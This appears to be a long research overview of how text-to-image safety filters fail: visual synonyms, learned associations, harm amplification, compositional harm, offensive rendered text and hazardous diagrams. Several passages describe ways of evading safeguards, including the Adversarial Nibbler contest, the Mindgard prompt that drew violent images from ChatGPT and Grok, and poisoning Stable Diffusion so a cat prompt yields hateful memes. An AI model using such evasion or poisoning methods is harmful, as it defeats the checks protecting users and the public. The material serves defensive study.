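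Qi and colleagues assembled 19,860 prompts and trained SafeGuider's classifier on about 80% of them. The collection contained 9,275 ordinary image captions, 8,585 prompts that referred indirectly to unsafe content, and 2,000 apparently nonsensical strings that led the generator to draw such content. The classifier gives each prompt a safety score from 0 to 1, and a prompt passes if it scores above 0.5.

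If a prompt fails, SafeGuider removes its tokens one at a time to find which ones lower the score most. It then searches for a subset of the tokens that scores at least 0.8 and whose encoding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original prompt's. On the researchers' hardware, the whole procedure added about 12 seconds to the 65 seconds it took to generate an image.

Qi and colleagues tested the classifier on the remaining prompts and on four collections it had not seen in training. It did worst on the sexual prompts in I2P, accepting 5.48% of them. On the same prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API accepted 91.0% and GuardT2I, the filter that translates encodings back into sentences, accepted 25.5%.

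SafeGuider had little effect on harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of captions from the source it had trained on and 0.15% of captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Since it alters requests instead of refusing them, every caption still produced a picture. On COCO, the pictures matched their captions equally well with and without the filter, scoring 28.41 on a standard measure. GuardT2I blocked 48% of the COCO captions. *SPOT* (2026) also found that GuardT2I and another earlier guard, LatentGuard, flagged many harmless captions.

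SafeGuider handles indirect wording well when the wording still hints at its subject. The 5.48% figure is weaker evidence about true visual synonyms, because Qi and colleagues describe the indirect prompts as euphemisms, implicit expressions and antonyms, many of which a careful reader could decode. The figure is also a percentage of prompts, all of which count as unsafe because of the collection they came from, regardless of the pictures they produce.

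The researchers' own measurements suggest that the classifier should be less reliable on naturally worded prompts, because their encodings are closer to those of harmless captions. On a scale where a higher number means a larger gap between two groups of encodings, the nonsense strings scored 0.993 against harmless captions and the indirect prompts only 0.496.

Huang and colleagues later ran SafeGuider on 89 nudity prompts and 121 violence prompts that used visual synonyms, and on explicit prompts from I2P. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the share that an automated detector marked as unsafe.

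| Prompts | No protection | With SafeGuider | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, explicit | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| Nudity, visual synonyms | 98% | 37% | 62% |
| Violence, explicit | 13% | 2% | 85% |
| Violence, visual synonyms | 65% | 11% | 83% |

For violence, SafeGuider reduced unsafe images by about the same proportion with either kind of prompt. For nudity, it did clearly worse on the synonyms, and 37% of the images were still unsafe. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 5.48%, because they count images made after SafeGuider had altered the prompts it flagged. The nudity detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so some of the 37% may be pictures that most policies allow. Huang and colleagues were comparing SafeGuider with their own defence, so they had no incentive to tune SafeGuider for synonyms.

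Training on visual synonyms would probably narrow the gap. When Huang and colleagues added examples of visual synonyms to the training of AdvUnlearn, a method that retrains the text encoder, the share of unsafe images fell from 17% to zero for nudity synonyms and from 23% to 7% for violence synonyms. However, the same procedure produced both the added examples and the test prompts, so wording that somebody invents later is likely to be harder to defend against.

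The approach also works on newer generators, several of which encode prompts with a general language model instead of CLIP. *InGuard* tested classifiers that used the encodings of five such generators. They wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for two separate text classifiers, and were also more accurate on every type of content. These false-positive rates are higher than SafeGuider's, probably because *InGuard* deliberately included harmless prompts close to prohibited subjects.

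An ambiguous prompt, such as "a pool of red liquid on a stone floor", has the same encoding whichever picture the model draws, so a classifier that reads only this encoding cannot determine which picture will result.

### Language models that judge the likely scene

A language model can instead predict what a picture of the request would probably show. Because it was trained on a lot of writing about how things look, it can infer that a described scene would resemble an injury even if no word in the request refers to one. The same reasoning lets it approve the chopped tomatoes. This method catches visual synonyms when the rest of the prompt makes the intended picture clear, including many that no blocklist or set of training examples contains.

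OpenAI appears to have moved in this direction during 2026. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, describes the check before generation as a set of text classifiers. By September, a later card described it as a set of language-model policy checks. The later card also added the intent behind the prompt to what OpenAI's monitor of inputs and finished pictures reasons about. The system may have changed less than the wording suggests, since a text classifier can itself be a language model. Neither card gives separate results for visual synonyms.

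Such a check still predicts the image without running the generator. It can predict what an illustrator would draw from the request, but a particular image model may have learned an association that no illustrator would share. More knowledge of the world also does not help the check predict which of two equally realistic pictures a prompt will produce.

Prompt filters are also limited by how much computing they can use. *InGuard* notes that real-time services tend to use small text classifiers, and that larger language models are more accurate but need more computing. Prompt filtering is attractive because it needs little computing, and a popular service would lose some of that advantage if its filter reasoned at length about every request.

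### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can rewrite an ambiguous prompt before the generator receives it, for example by changing a request for red liquid in a kitchen to "tomato juice in a glass jug". A filter can only accept or refuse the original prompt, whereas rewriting replaces it with one that is less likely to produce a violating image. The minimum error for prompt-only filters therefore does not limit how many violating images rewriting can prevent.

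OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 suggest that training a model to turn violating requests into safe ones can have a large effect. OpenAI trained the model's thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing it, to do this. It then ran the same 3,112 prompts, all designed to produce violating images, through the standard and thinking modes. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images from standard mode violated the policy, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode over repeated runs. OpenAI attributes the difference to the training. The prompts covered every category of its policy, so the result does not show how well the method works on visual synonyms specifically. The violating images that thinking mode still produced were harder to predict from the text. The prompt check caught 47.8% of them, compared with 77.2% in standard mode.

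A system can also change a prompt's encoding without changing its words, as *InGuard* does for risky prompts. It finds the tokens most closely connected with 34 prohibited concepts, such as blood and the names of the protected characters, and removes the part of those tokens' encodings that points towards the concepts. Across the five generators, this made between 30% and 68% of the unsafe images safe. It also noticeably changed between 1.2% and 7.5% of the harmless images, depending on the generator.

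The method relies on a list of concepts, which probably makes it weak against visual synonyms. Visual synonyms have distant encodings by definition, so if the list contains "blood", the method may remove little from "spilled red paint".

Rewriting in words avoids that problem but can give people something they did not ask for. An artist who legitimately wants an ambiguous red stain may get a jug of tomato juice instead, whereas a refusal would at least have told them why they couldn't have the stain. Careful rewriting also takes time. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI tested a second language model that revised the prompts ChatGPT had written, mainly to describe people in more varied ways. The best version raised a score for following the company's guidelines from 64.0 to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without the second model, citing speed and user experience as well as performance.

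Removing a word from a prompt does not guarantee that its subject stays out of the picture. ChatGPT deleted the names of public figures from prompts for DALL·E 3, yet an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had named. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images showed a public figure, whether or not the request named one. OpenAI responded by adding refusals to ChatGPT, extending its blocklist of names, and using a classifier to detect and remove finished images that showed public figures.

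## Content the prompt never mentions

Deleting a name from a prompt has not always kept that person out of the picture, because the model has to fill in many details that the prompt leaves out. A prompt for a street at night may not specify the weather, the shop signs or the pedestrians' clothes, but the picture needs all of them. The details the model adds can come from the prompt's meaning or from the model's training.

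Implied content is what a careful reader would expect in the picture even though the prompt does not state it. The prompt "The scene of a serious road accident" does not mention injuries, but few readers would be surprised to see some. A learned association is something a particular model adds because of its training, which no reader could foresee from the prompt. For example, OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 commonly covered the eyes of people described as blind, even when the prompt was about a young woman reading a Braille book in a cosy room.

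Let $g$ be the estimate of the violation probability, $q$, that a careful reader would make without having used the model. For implied content, $g$ is about as high as $q$, so a filter that interprets the prompt well enough can catch it. For a learned association, $q$ is far above $g$. Interpreting the prompt better brings the filter's estimate closer to $g$, but to estimate $q$, the filter also needs information about the model, such as test images or facts about its training data.

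### Adversarial Nibbler

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public competition for collecting prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful images. A participant typed a prompt into a website and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. If an image was harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt and answer questions about both. Five professional raters then judged the prompt and the image, and the participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

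The 214 participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Some used visual synonyms such as red paint, but for half of the submissions, participants reported using no particular technique.

Quaye and colleagues also ran proprietary safety classifiers on the prompts and the images. Their counts can be used to compare three checks on the same prompt-image pairs, with the raters' verdict on each image as the standard.

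| Check | Unsafe images caught | Safe images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers on the prompt | 20% | 32% |
| Human raters' verdict on the prompt | 56% | 29% |
| Image classifiers on the picture | 86% | 13% |

The text classifiers blocked a larger share of the safe images than of the unsafe ones. They would do much better on ordinary requests, since the competition rewarded people for finding prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful images.

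Better interpretation of the prompts can close the gap between 20% and 56%, which comes largely from 504 prompts that the classifiers passed but the raters did not. Of these prompts, 87% had led to unsafe images. The classifiers missed such prompts most often when the wording included coded language or visual synonyms, or targeted people's sexual orientation. The raters could work out from the context what the picture was likely to show. Current language models would probably catch many of these prompts too.

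The other 44% of the unsafe images, about 470, came from prompts that most of the raters considered safe. This is the best count of learned associations in the data, but it is rough. The raters judged the images as well as the prompts, so seeing an unsafe image may have made them more likely to find a problem in its prompt. Participants could also choose the worst of 12 images and try again as often as they liked, so some of the 470 may be rare results that depended on a particular random seed. Because of this selection, the competition cannot show how often ordinary prompts produce unsafe images.

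The words in the prompts hint at what the models had learned. Quaye and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they occurred with each type of harm than chance would predict. For sexual images, the top-ranked words included several illustrators' names and general style terms such as "digital", "render" and "detail", none of which describes a body. One participant contributed more than a third of all submissions, and although the researchers analyzed only a sample of that person's prompts, the list may still partly reflect individual habits.

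The models in the competition are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) automated the search for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images, and found them for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, among other recent generators.

### Harm amplification

A group at Google gave the mismatch between prompt and picture a formal definition. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, assign one harm score to the prompt and another to the image. Harm amplification occurs when

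$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau,$$

where $H(i)$ is the score of the image, $H(t)$ is the score of the text and $\tau$ is a margin that the operator chooses.

The definition covers both implied content and learned associations, and the amount of amplification measured depends on how the prompt is scored. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and an image of a road accident scores 0.7. The image counts as amplified if a simple classifier gives the prompt 0.1, but not if a careful reader gives it 0.6 because injuries are likely. With a learned association, every reader scores the prompt near zero, so a more careful reading doesn't remove the amplification.

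Scores from a text classifier and an image classifier may not be on the same scale, so Hao and colleagues proposed three ways to compare them. The first needs a large sample of ordinary use, so they took 497,157 prompts from internal testing of generative models and made four images from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, without safety filters. They sorted the prompts into five bands by text score and found the image score that only 5% of the images in each band exceeded. They used a straight line through these five values as the threshold. An image above the line was unusually harmful for a prompt with that text score.

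The second method sorts prompts and images into the same five bands and flags images in a higher band than their prompts. It needs no sample, but the two classifiers must use similar scales. The third is for researchers who have no safety classifiers. It uses CLIP to measure how close the prompt and the image each are to 15 words for a type of harm. If the image is closer than the prompt by more than a set margin, the method counts it as amplified.

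Hao and colleagues tested all three on 1,125 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They counted an image as truly amplified if a larger share of raters found harm in it than in its prompt. Precision in the table is the share of flagged cases that were truly amplified.

| Method | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
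| Threshold from a large sample | 86.4% | 98.5% | 46.0% | 83.1% |
| Comparison of bands | 91.0% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| Similarity in CLIP | 58.5% | 92.0% | 32.2% | 56.6% |

The first two methods worked well for sexual content, but every method performed poorly on violence, possibly because the classifiers were less accurate or the raters less consistent. None of the methods measures how common harm amplification is in everyday use. The first method flags roughly the top 5% of images in each band by design, and the test pairs came from people who were looking for failures.

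Hao and colleagues found that images of people perceived as female were significantly more likely to be more sexual than their prompts, but they found no significant difference between the sexes for violence. For a prompt about a person venting frustration, a map of the model's attention linked a splatter of blood in the picture mainly to the word "frustration". Another prompt named only a man's race and sexual orientation but produced a sexualised image. When the researchers kept the seed the same and changed one term at a time, changing the race made little difference, but changing the sexual orientation made the image much less sexual. A reader could not have learned this from the prompt without running the model.

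### Suggestive images and famous faces in DALL·E 3

In early testing of DALL·E 3, the detailed picnic prompt sometimes led to suggestive images. It described a person in a park with snacks on a checkered blanket and did not mention the person's body or clothing. Another of OpenAI's examples described a woman's shocked expression, with her mouth open and her arms folded near her chest. OpenAI saw such results for all genders but found them especially noticeable in images of women, which it attributed to a tendency of image models to objectify people.

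By launch, OpenAI had reduced the problem with several changes, including the method that steers the sampler away from suggestive images. On a set of prompts designed to bring out unrequested suggestive content, the rate of such content fell to 0.7%. The prompts had not changed, so a filter that reads only text would have treated them the same before and after.

The early version of DALL·E 3 also drew recognisable people from general descriptions such as "a famous pop-star". In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT had replaced a basketball star's name with "a professional basketball player". Famous people probably dominate the training images for descriptions like these, so the description alone can produce a particular face. "A famous pop-star" is close to implied content, since a reader might expect some celebrity. But "a professional basketball player" could be any of thousands of people,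 and which one the model draws depends on its training.

### How training data creates associations

During training, the program adds noise to an image and the network estimates that noise, using the image's caption as a guide. The estimates are more accurate when they account for what usually appears in images with similar captions. Web captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the network learns to associate a caption's words with things the caption doesn't mention.

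Suppose 1,000 training captions name a certain style of painting, and 300 of the pictures show nudes, although hardly any of the captions say so. The network learns nudity as part of the style, so a user who asks for a portrait in that style may get a nude. Guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect, so it can make nudes more common in the output than they were in the training pictures.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data*, looked for sexual associations of this kind in nine versions of CLIP. They collected 20 ordinary photographs each of women and men in a profession, leaving out any that were suggestive. For every photograph $x$, they calculated a score $s(x)$, its average similarity to descriptions of a sexual partner minus its average similarity to descriptions of the profession. They then compared the women's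 photographs, $W$, with the men's, $M$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in W} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in M} s(x)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x \in W \cup M}\, s(x)}$$

A positive $d$ means the model associates the women more closely with sex. Researchers conventionally call a value of 0.8 large. For business leaders, the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models, and $d$ reached 1.20. The difference was significant in seven models for doctors and in three for scientists.

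Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses only CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP's associations between images and text may not appear in the pictures the model generates. Wolfe and colleagues therefore also tested the generator, making 100 images with different seeds from a prompt that gave only the subject's sex and age, which was 18. A detector marked 42% of the images of female subjects as sexual, compared with at most 9% for male subjects. The detector also counted images that were sexual but not pornographic, which some policies allow. Even so, a careful reader would have put $g$ close to zero for the prompt with a female subject, while $q$ was about 0.42 by the detector's definition.

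Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely a model's associations follow its data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of people in nearly 200 million image regions. Where captions contained crime-related words, people perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and men appeared 57% more often.

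They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures of people for each of thousands of words, mostly for occupations and social roles. For each word, they compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in the training collection. A straight-line relationship between the two shares explained about 64% of the variation between words. The two versions had actually learned from a larger collection of the same type, so the link with their own training data may be stronger.

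Someone with access to the training data could therefore predict much of what a model associates with a word, at least for gender. The remaining third or so of the variation may come from the training process or from indirect links, where a word often appears with another that has its own associations.

Associations can also differ from those that earlier studies suggest. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports people's ratings of generated images of men, women and non-binary people. Raters scored images from negatively worded prompts higher for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, whatever the subject's gender. Images of women from neutral prompts scored significantly lower. An operator who knew only Wolfe and colleagues' results would have expected neutral prompts about women to be the main concern.

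### The same prompt on different models

A filter trained for one model can misjudge prompts on another, because a prompt that is safe on one can be unsafe on the other. The two models may have learned from different images, or their developers may have corrected different faults. Wolfe and colleagues also ran their prompts on VQGAN-CLIP, an older type of generator. Like Stable Diffusion, it sexualised female subjects much more often than male ones, but its rates were different and varied with the subject's age in a way that Stable Diffusion's did not. Results can also change within a single product, as they did for the picnic prompt after an update.

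An attacker can make a model draw unsafe images from harmless prompts by poisoning it, which means training it on chosen pairs of images and captions. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) poisoned Stable Diffusion so that a harmless prompt, such as one for a photo of a cat, produced hateful memes.

The first models that Wu and colleagues poisoned were fairly easy to notice, because prompts for related subjects also began to produce the memes. Their second method reduced this side effect. They point out that a company could use a poisoned model without knowing it, since many services build on models published by others or pay an outside firm for training.

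On a poisoned model, the chosen prompt can have a $q$ close to 1 while its $g$ stays at zero. Neither reading the prompt more carefully nor measuring $q$ on a clean copy of the same model will reveal this. Testing the poisoned model will reveal it only if somebody tries the chosen prompt or one close to it. The operator's best protection at this stage is to know who trained the model and on what data.

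### Content added by prompt expansion

When a language model expands a short request into a longer prompt, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3, it can add content that leads to an image that breaks the content policy. Suppose a user asks for "a market in the evening" and the filter approves the request. The language model then adds a butcher's stall with freshly slaughtered animals. Because the filter never checked that addition, the resulting image may be too graphic for the policy.

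The additions can be hard to predict. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes. It was following an instruction to describe people in more varied ways, though the scene did not need any people.

The obvious fix is to check the expanded prompt before generating the image. This catches any prohibited content that the language model has written down. It can also help with implied content. If the model expands "the scene of a serious road accident" into a description of an injured cyclist beside a crushed bicycle, a filter can assess the injury directly instead of inferring it. If the expanded prompt fails the check, the service can have the language model write a different version, which is fairer to the user than refusing the request over something they did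 not ask for.

The generator still adds learned associations after it receives the expanded prompt. More detail leaves it fewer gaps to fill, and OpenAI found that specific descriptions reduced some of DALL·E 3's biases. But each added word can bring new associations. When a prompt for a concert described the guitarist as Asian, DALL·E 3 tended to draw the violinist beside him as Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park also changed the park's appearance.

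OpenAI's tests on public figures give some idea of how much gets past the language model. OpenAI tested the launch version of DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts from the early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them. The image generation component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% still resulted in a picture of a public figure. The later checks therefore stopped about 44% of the prompts that ChatGPT accepted. Some of those may have been harmless images blocked by mistake, so 44% is an upper limit on what the later checks correctly stopped. On 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures more openly, the launch version produced no images of public figures, compared with 2.5% of images from the early version.

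### The ChatGPT case of June 2026

In June 2026, the BBC reported that ChatGPT had produced violent and sexual content in response to a prompt that mentioned neither. Researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, discovered the prompt. They had slightly altered a widely used prompt that was originally meant to be funny, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

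InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's article, adds that the researchers used GPT-5.4, then the second most recent public version. Some of the pictures showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor of computer science at Lancaster University, called the instruction completely innocent and was particularly concerned that the model had produced such scenes without direct instructions.

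The user's text did not mention the violence, so either the language model or the image generator must have added it. A check on the expanded prompt could have caught it if the language model wrote it there, but only a check during or after generation could have caught it if the image generator added it. The pictures reached the researchers, so the checks on finished images also failed.

OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of request, and that it combines automated moderation with human review. InternetUA reports that the researchers then found other ways to get similar images, though they acknowledged that OpenAI was still working on the problem.

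A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok. Mindgard found that Grok would produce images of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. An association unique to one model would be unlikely to appear in another company's product. The two systems may have learned similar associations from similar images on the web, or their language models may fill in open-ended requests similarly. The reported images show that the instruction's violation probability was above zero on both systems, but not how high.

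## Allowed parts, prohibited whole

The Mindgard pictures contained things the prompt had not mentioned, but a picture can also violate a policy when the model draws exactly what the user described. For example, a prompt might ask for a smiling cartoon bear waving in front of wooden barracks and a barbed-wire fence. Most policies allow cartoon bears, and they allow drawings of prison camps for history lessons, but the two together can look like a joke about mass murder. Similarly, the slogan "Time to go home" is ordinary above an office clock but hostile beside a family of immigrants.

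This is compositional harm: every element of the picture is acceptable, but the arrangement is not. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, define it for two concepts, $v_1$ and $v_2$, as

$$F(v_1) = 1, \quad F(v_2) = 1, \quad F(G(v_1, v_2)) = 0.$$

Here $G(v_1, v_2)$ is the picture the generator makes from both concepts, and $F$ is 1 for acceptable content and 0 for unacceptable content. Both concepts must be visible in the picture, which excludes pictures that are harmful for an unrelated reason. Filtering the training data does not rule out compositional harm, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately.

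Zhang and colleagues built a test set from 51 pairs of concepts. A language model proposed candidates, and experts kept the pairs they considered acceptable separately but harmful in combination. The researchers then tested 13 generators, five of which appear below. GPT-image-2 received 510 prompts from the test set, and the other generators received 5,851.

| Generator | Both concepts appeared | Harmful whole, share of all prompts | Harmful whole, when both appeared |
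|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 41% | 85% |
| SDXL | 77% | 72% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-image-2 | 88% | 84% | 96% |

The generators that followed instructions better produced the harmful combination more often. Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems safer mainly because it left out one of the concepts about half the time.

The figures for FLUX.1 are probably too high, since the researchers used its pictures to decide which prompts to keep. The scores also came from an automatic classifier whose training data labelled every picture of a listed pair as unsafe, so it may have learned to recognise the pairs rather than the harm. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on this dataset (0.83) but only moderately on combinations absent from its training data (0.49).

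### Why a list of combinations falls short

An operator could add a blocklist of combinations, but 1,000 allowed concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If the list must also specify who does what to whom, 100 possible actions turn the pairs into almost 100 million events.

A large company could generate pictures for every pair of 1,000 concepts. Sixteen images per pair would come to about 8 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's users make in a week. But 1,000 concepts is a small vocabulary, and 10,000 would give about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. People or a model would also have to judge the results, and their judgements would go out of date. A news event or a new meme can give an innocent pair a hostile meaning, sometimes one that only certain audiences recognise.

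Even a complete list of harmful combinations would block too much, because most of them also have harmless uses. The 51 pairs that Zhang and colleagues kept include a city with a sandstorm and Notre-Dame with flames, which they classed as societal harm. Notre-Dame burned in 2019, and a filter that blocked the pair would block illustrations of that fire. Many companies would presumably allow both scenes, so the percentages in the table do not measure violations of any particular policy.

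Training a classifier on known combinations works better than listing them, but like a list, the classifier can miss new ones. Zhang and colleagues retrained two classifiers that inspect finished pictures. When the test used pairs from the training data, recall rose from 21% to 91% for one and from 25% to 85% for the other. On new pairs, they caught only 68% and 70%.

### Judging who does what to whom

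Two prompts can use the same words for different events. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. A filter that checks only which words are present treats the two alike. Content policies often depend on this kind of difference. "A crowd pulls down the dictator's statue" and "a crowd salutes the dictator's statue" involve the same people and the same object, but only the second might be propaganda.

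A classifier that processes the whole sentence can take word order into account, but it may not learn to do so reliably if the vocabulary alone is enough to label most of its training examples. CLIP, whose text encoder some prompt filters use, has a related weakness. The Winoground test contains 400 sets of pictures and captions, and the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. In early evaluations, CLIP matched captions to pictures only slightly more often than chance.

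Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason why compositional harm is hard to detect. FLUX.1's attention maps linked each concept to its own part of the picture but showed no distinct response to the harmful relation. CLIP's encodings of the combined pictures lay near or between the encodings of the harmless parts, so a check that measures closeness to known harmful concepts would flag few of these pictures.

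Even so, an ordinary text classifier, NSFW-T, caught 83% of the prompts in the test. The language model that wrote those prompts had instructions to bring out the harm through how the two concepts interact, so the wording may have contained hints. The classifier's published recall, precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the prompts for safe pictures.

In 2024, even language models were still poor at judging relations between the parts of a prompt. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, studied pictures in which a harmless scene and a harmless sign became offensive together. They tested filters on 7,000 prompts, of which one in five was unsafe, so a filter that passed everything would have been right 80% of the time. GPT-3.5's best accuracy was 68%, with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's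 o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 71%.

Newer models do much better on a related task. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects pictures such as diagrams, forged records and posters, whose harm depends on how text, graphics and layout work together. It tests detectors on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones in the same formats. Image-safety classifiers given only the picture caught 1.6% to 44.0% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% when it applied a general safety policy.

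Its recall rose to 90.8% when the researchers broke the judgement into separate questions. These were whether the picture contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visual presentation supported it and, finally, whether any context made the picture harmless. Neither version of GPT-5.4 flagged any of the 200 harmless pictures, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

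These results come from finished pictures, so a prompt filter might do worse. But an operator could still ask the same questions about any prompt that describes its scene in enough detail.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a training method that could also help, though it is for models that answer questions about images. The method pairs each image with two questions. The model learns to refuse the one that is harmful only in combination with the image and to answer the other, which is harmless, so it cannot succeed by refusing every question about that image. Developers of a prompt filter could use the same approach, for example by pairing the waving bear prompt with one for a respectful drawing of the same camp.

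### Words drawn inside the picture

Early diffusion models could hardly spell, but many recent ones can draw readable signs and captions. In 2026, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested four of them on offensive words. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 437 offensive words with 218 prompt templates, including one for a little panda holding a sign. The researchers extracted the text from the pictures with character recognition and ran a toxicity classifier on it. The classifier flagged 50% of the pictures from SDXL, 61% from DeepFloyd IF, 76% from Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% from FLUX. The true share of pictures with recognisable offensive text is probably higher, because the classifier can miss a slightly misspelled word that a person would still recognise.

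A prompt filter could have stopped these requests. The same toxicity classifier flagged every offensive word in the prompts, as expected, since the researchers had used it to select the words.

Prompt filters have more trouble when the generator adds words that are not in the prompt. For instance, when Kumar and colleagues asked for the word "Newspaper", models often drew a whole page of text, which no prompt filter could have checked in advance.

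The picture can also change what the words mean. An earlier version of the paper, by Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), gives the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital sign but can become a sexual remark about ethnicity when it appears beside certain people. None of the toxicity classifiers the researchers tried flagged the phrase.

To protect open models as well, Kumar and colleagues changed the model itself. Earlier research had traced the drawing of text to a few attention layers, and the researchers retrained only those. For each offensive prompt, they made a picture containing the offensive word and an otherwise identical picture containing a harmless word of similar meaning. They added noise to the offensive picture, gave the model the offensive prompt, and trained it to produce the harmless picture. When they instead retrained all the attention layers of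 the same type in Stable Diffusion 3, the method had much less effect on offensive words.

In a user study, the method reduced the share of offensive text that people recognised from 78.7% to 26.6%. It also worked on misspelled offensive words, which it had not been trained on. But it reduced the share of harmless text that people could read from 83.4% to 55.4%, a serious loss for anyone designing a poster or a shop sign. It would also not stop a model from writing "Time to go home" beside the immigrant family, because none of those words is offensive.

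### Diagrams and infographics

Text in a picture can also carry instructions. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tried to get the model to draw infographics and other pictures that could help an untrained person make dangerous substances, such as biological toxins. An expert on biological weapons reviewed the results and found that a few were accurate enough to be potentially helpful.

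OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and its safety reasoning model applies that policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. On a test set of 772 images, this monitor performed about as well as OpenAI's similar monitors for text, though the company did not publish the figures.

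Accurate details make such a diagram dangerous, and the user does not have to supply them. In its thinking mode, Images 2.0 can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a well-researched picture. A prompt filter cannot check details that the model adds later. It can refuse the whole subject, but that would also block biology teachers' requests.

Harmful information can be more useful as a picture than as text. Zhu and colleagues asked five people to compare 100 generated pictures with text versions of the same content. For each of the five types of harmful use in the study, they found the pictures more useful on average. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and fake screens.

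Current generators seldom refuse requests for such pictures. The 11 that Zhu and colleagues tested refused an average of 2.45% of 669 prompts, and GPT Image 2 had the highest rate, at 5.38%. At least four of five human reviewers had agreed that each prompt had a clear harmful objective, so that objective could be identified from the text. The safeguards may have screened for prohibited scenes rather than harmful uses.

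### When a reader can foresee the scene

A capable language model could assess the whole scene a prompt describes instead of the separate parts. This should work well when the prompt states both the elements and how they relate. The bear prompt specifies where the bear stands and what it is doing, so a model with some knowledge of history can recognise the problem.

Better generators produce compositional harm more often, but their pictures are also more predictable, which makes the harm easier to foresee. Refusing every harmful combination in the test by Zhang and colleagues would have been a mistake for 59% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for only 9% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

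A prompt that lists elements without relating them is harder to judge. "A cartoon bear, a war memorial and a crowd" could produce a picture of a bear laying a wreath or dancing on the steps. Li, Le and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* that the seed strongly influences where objects go. With one seed, Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to place objects side by side with plenty of room, and 14 of 16 pictures matched their prompts. With another, it often squeezed objects into small areas, and only 3 of 16 matched.

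Current generators follow explicit layout instructions more reliably than earlier ones. But if a prompt asks only for a street scene with a slogan on a wall and a family walking past, a small change in position can determine whether the slogan seems to be about the family.

When a user uploads a picture and asks the model to add an object, a filter that reads only the request also can't check what the picture already contains. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-image-2 on such edits, each time starting from a harmless picture of one concept and asking the model to add the other. About 30% of the edits produced a harmful picture. The rate was lower than for text prompts, mainly because only 41% of the edited pictures contained both concepts.

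A filter that predicts the scene correctly must also assess the scene's purpose. Art Spiegelman's graphic novel *Maus* tells a Holocaust survivor's story with Jews drawn as mice, and a description of one of its panels could look much like the bear prompt. Satire often relies on combinations that seem inappropriate, and history and news illustrations need scenes of war and disaster.

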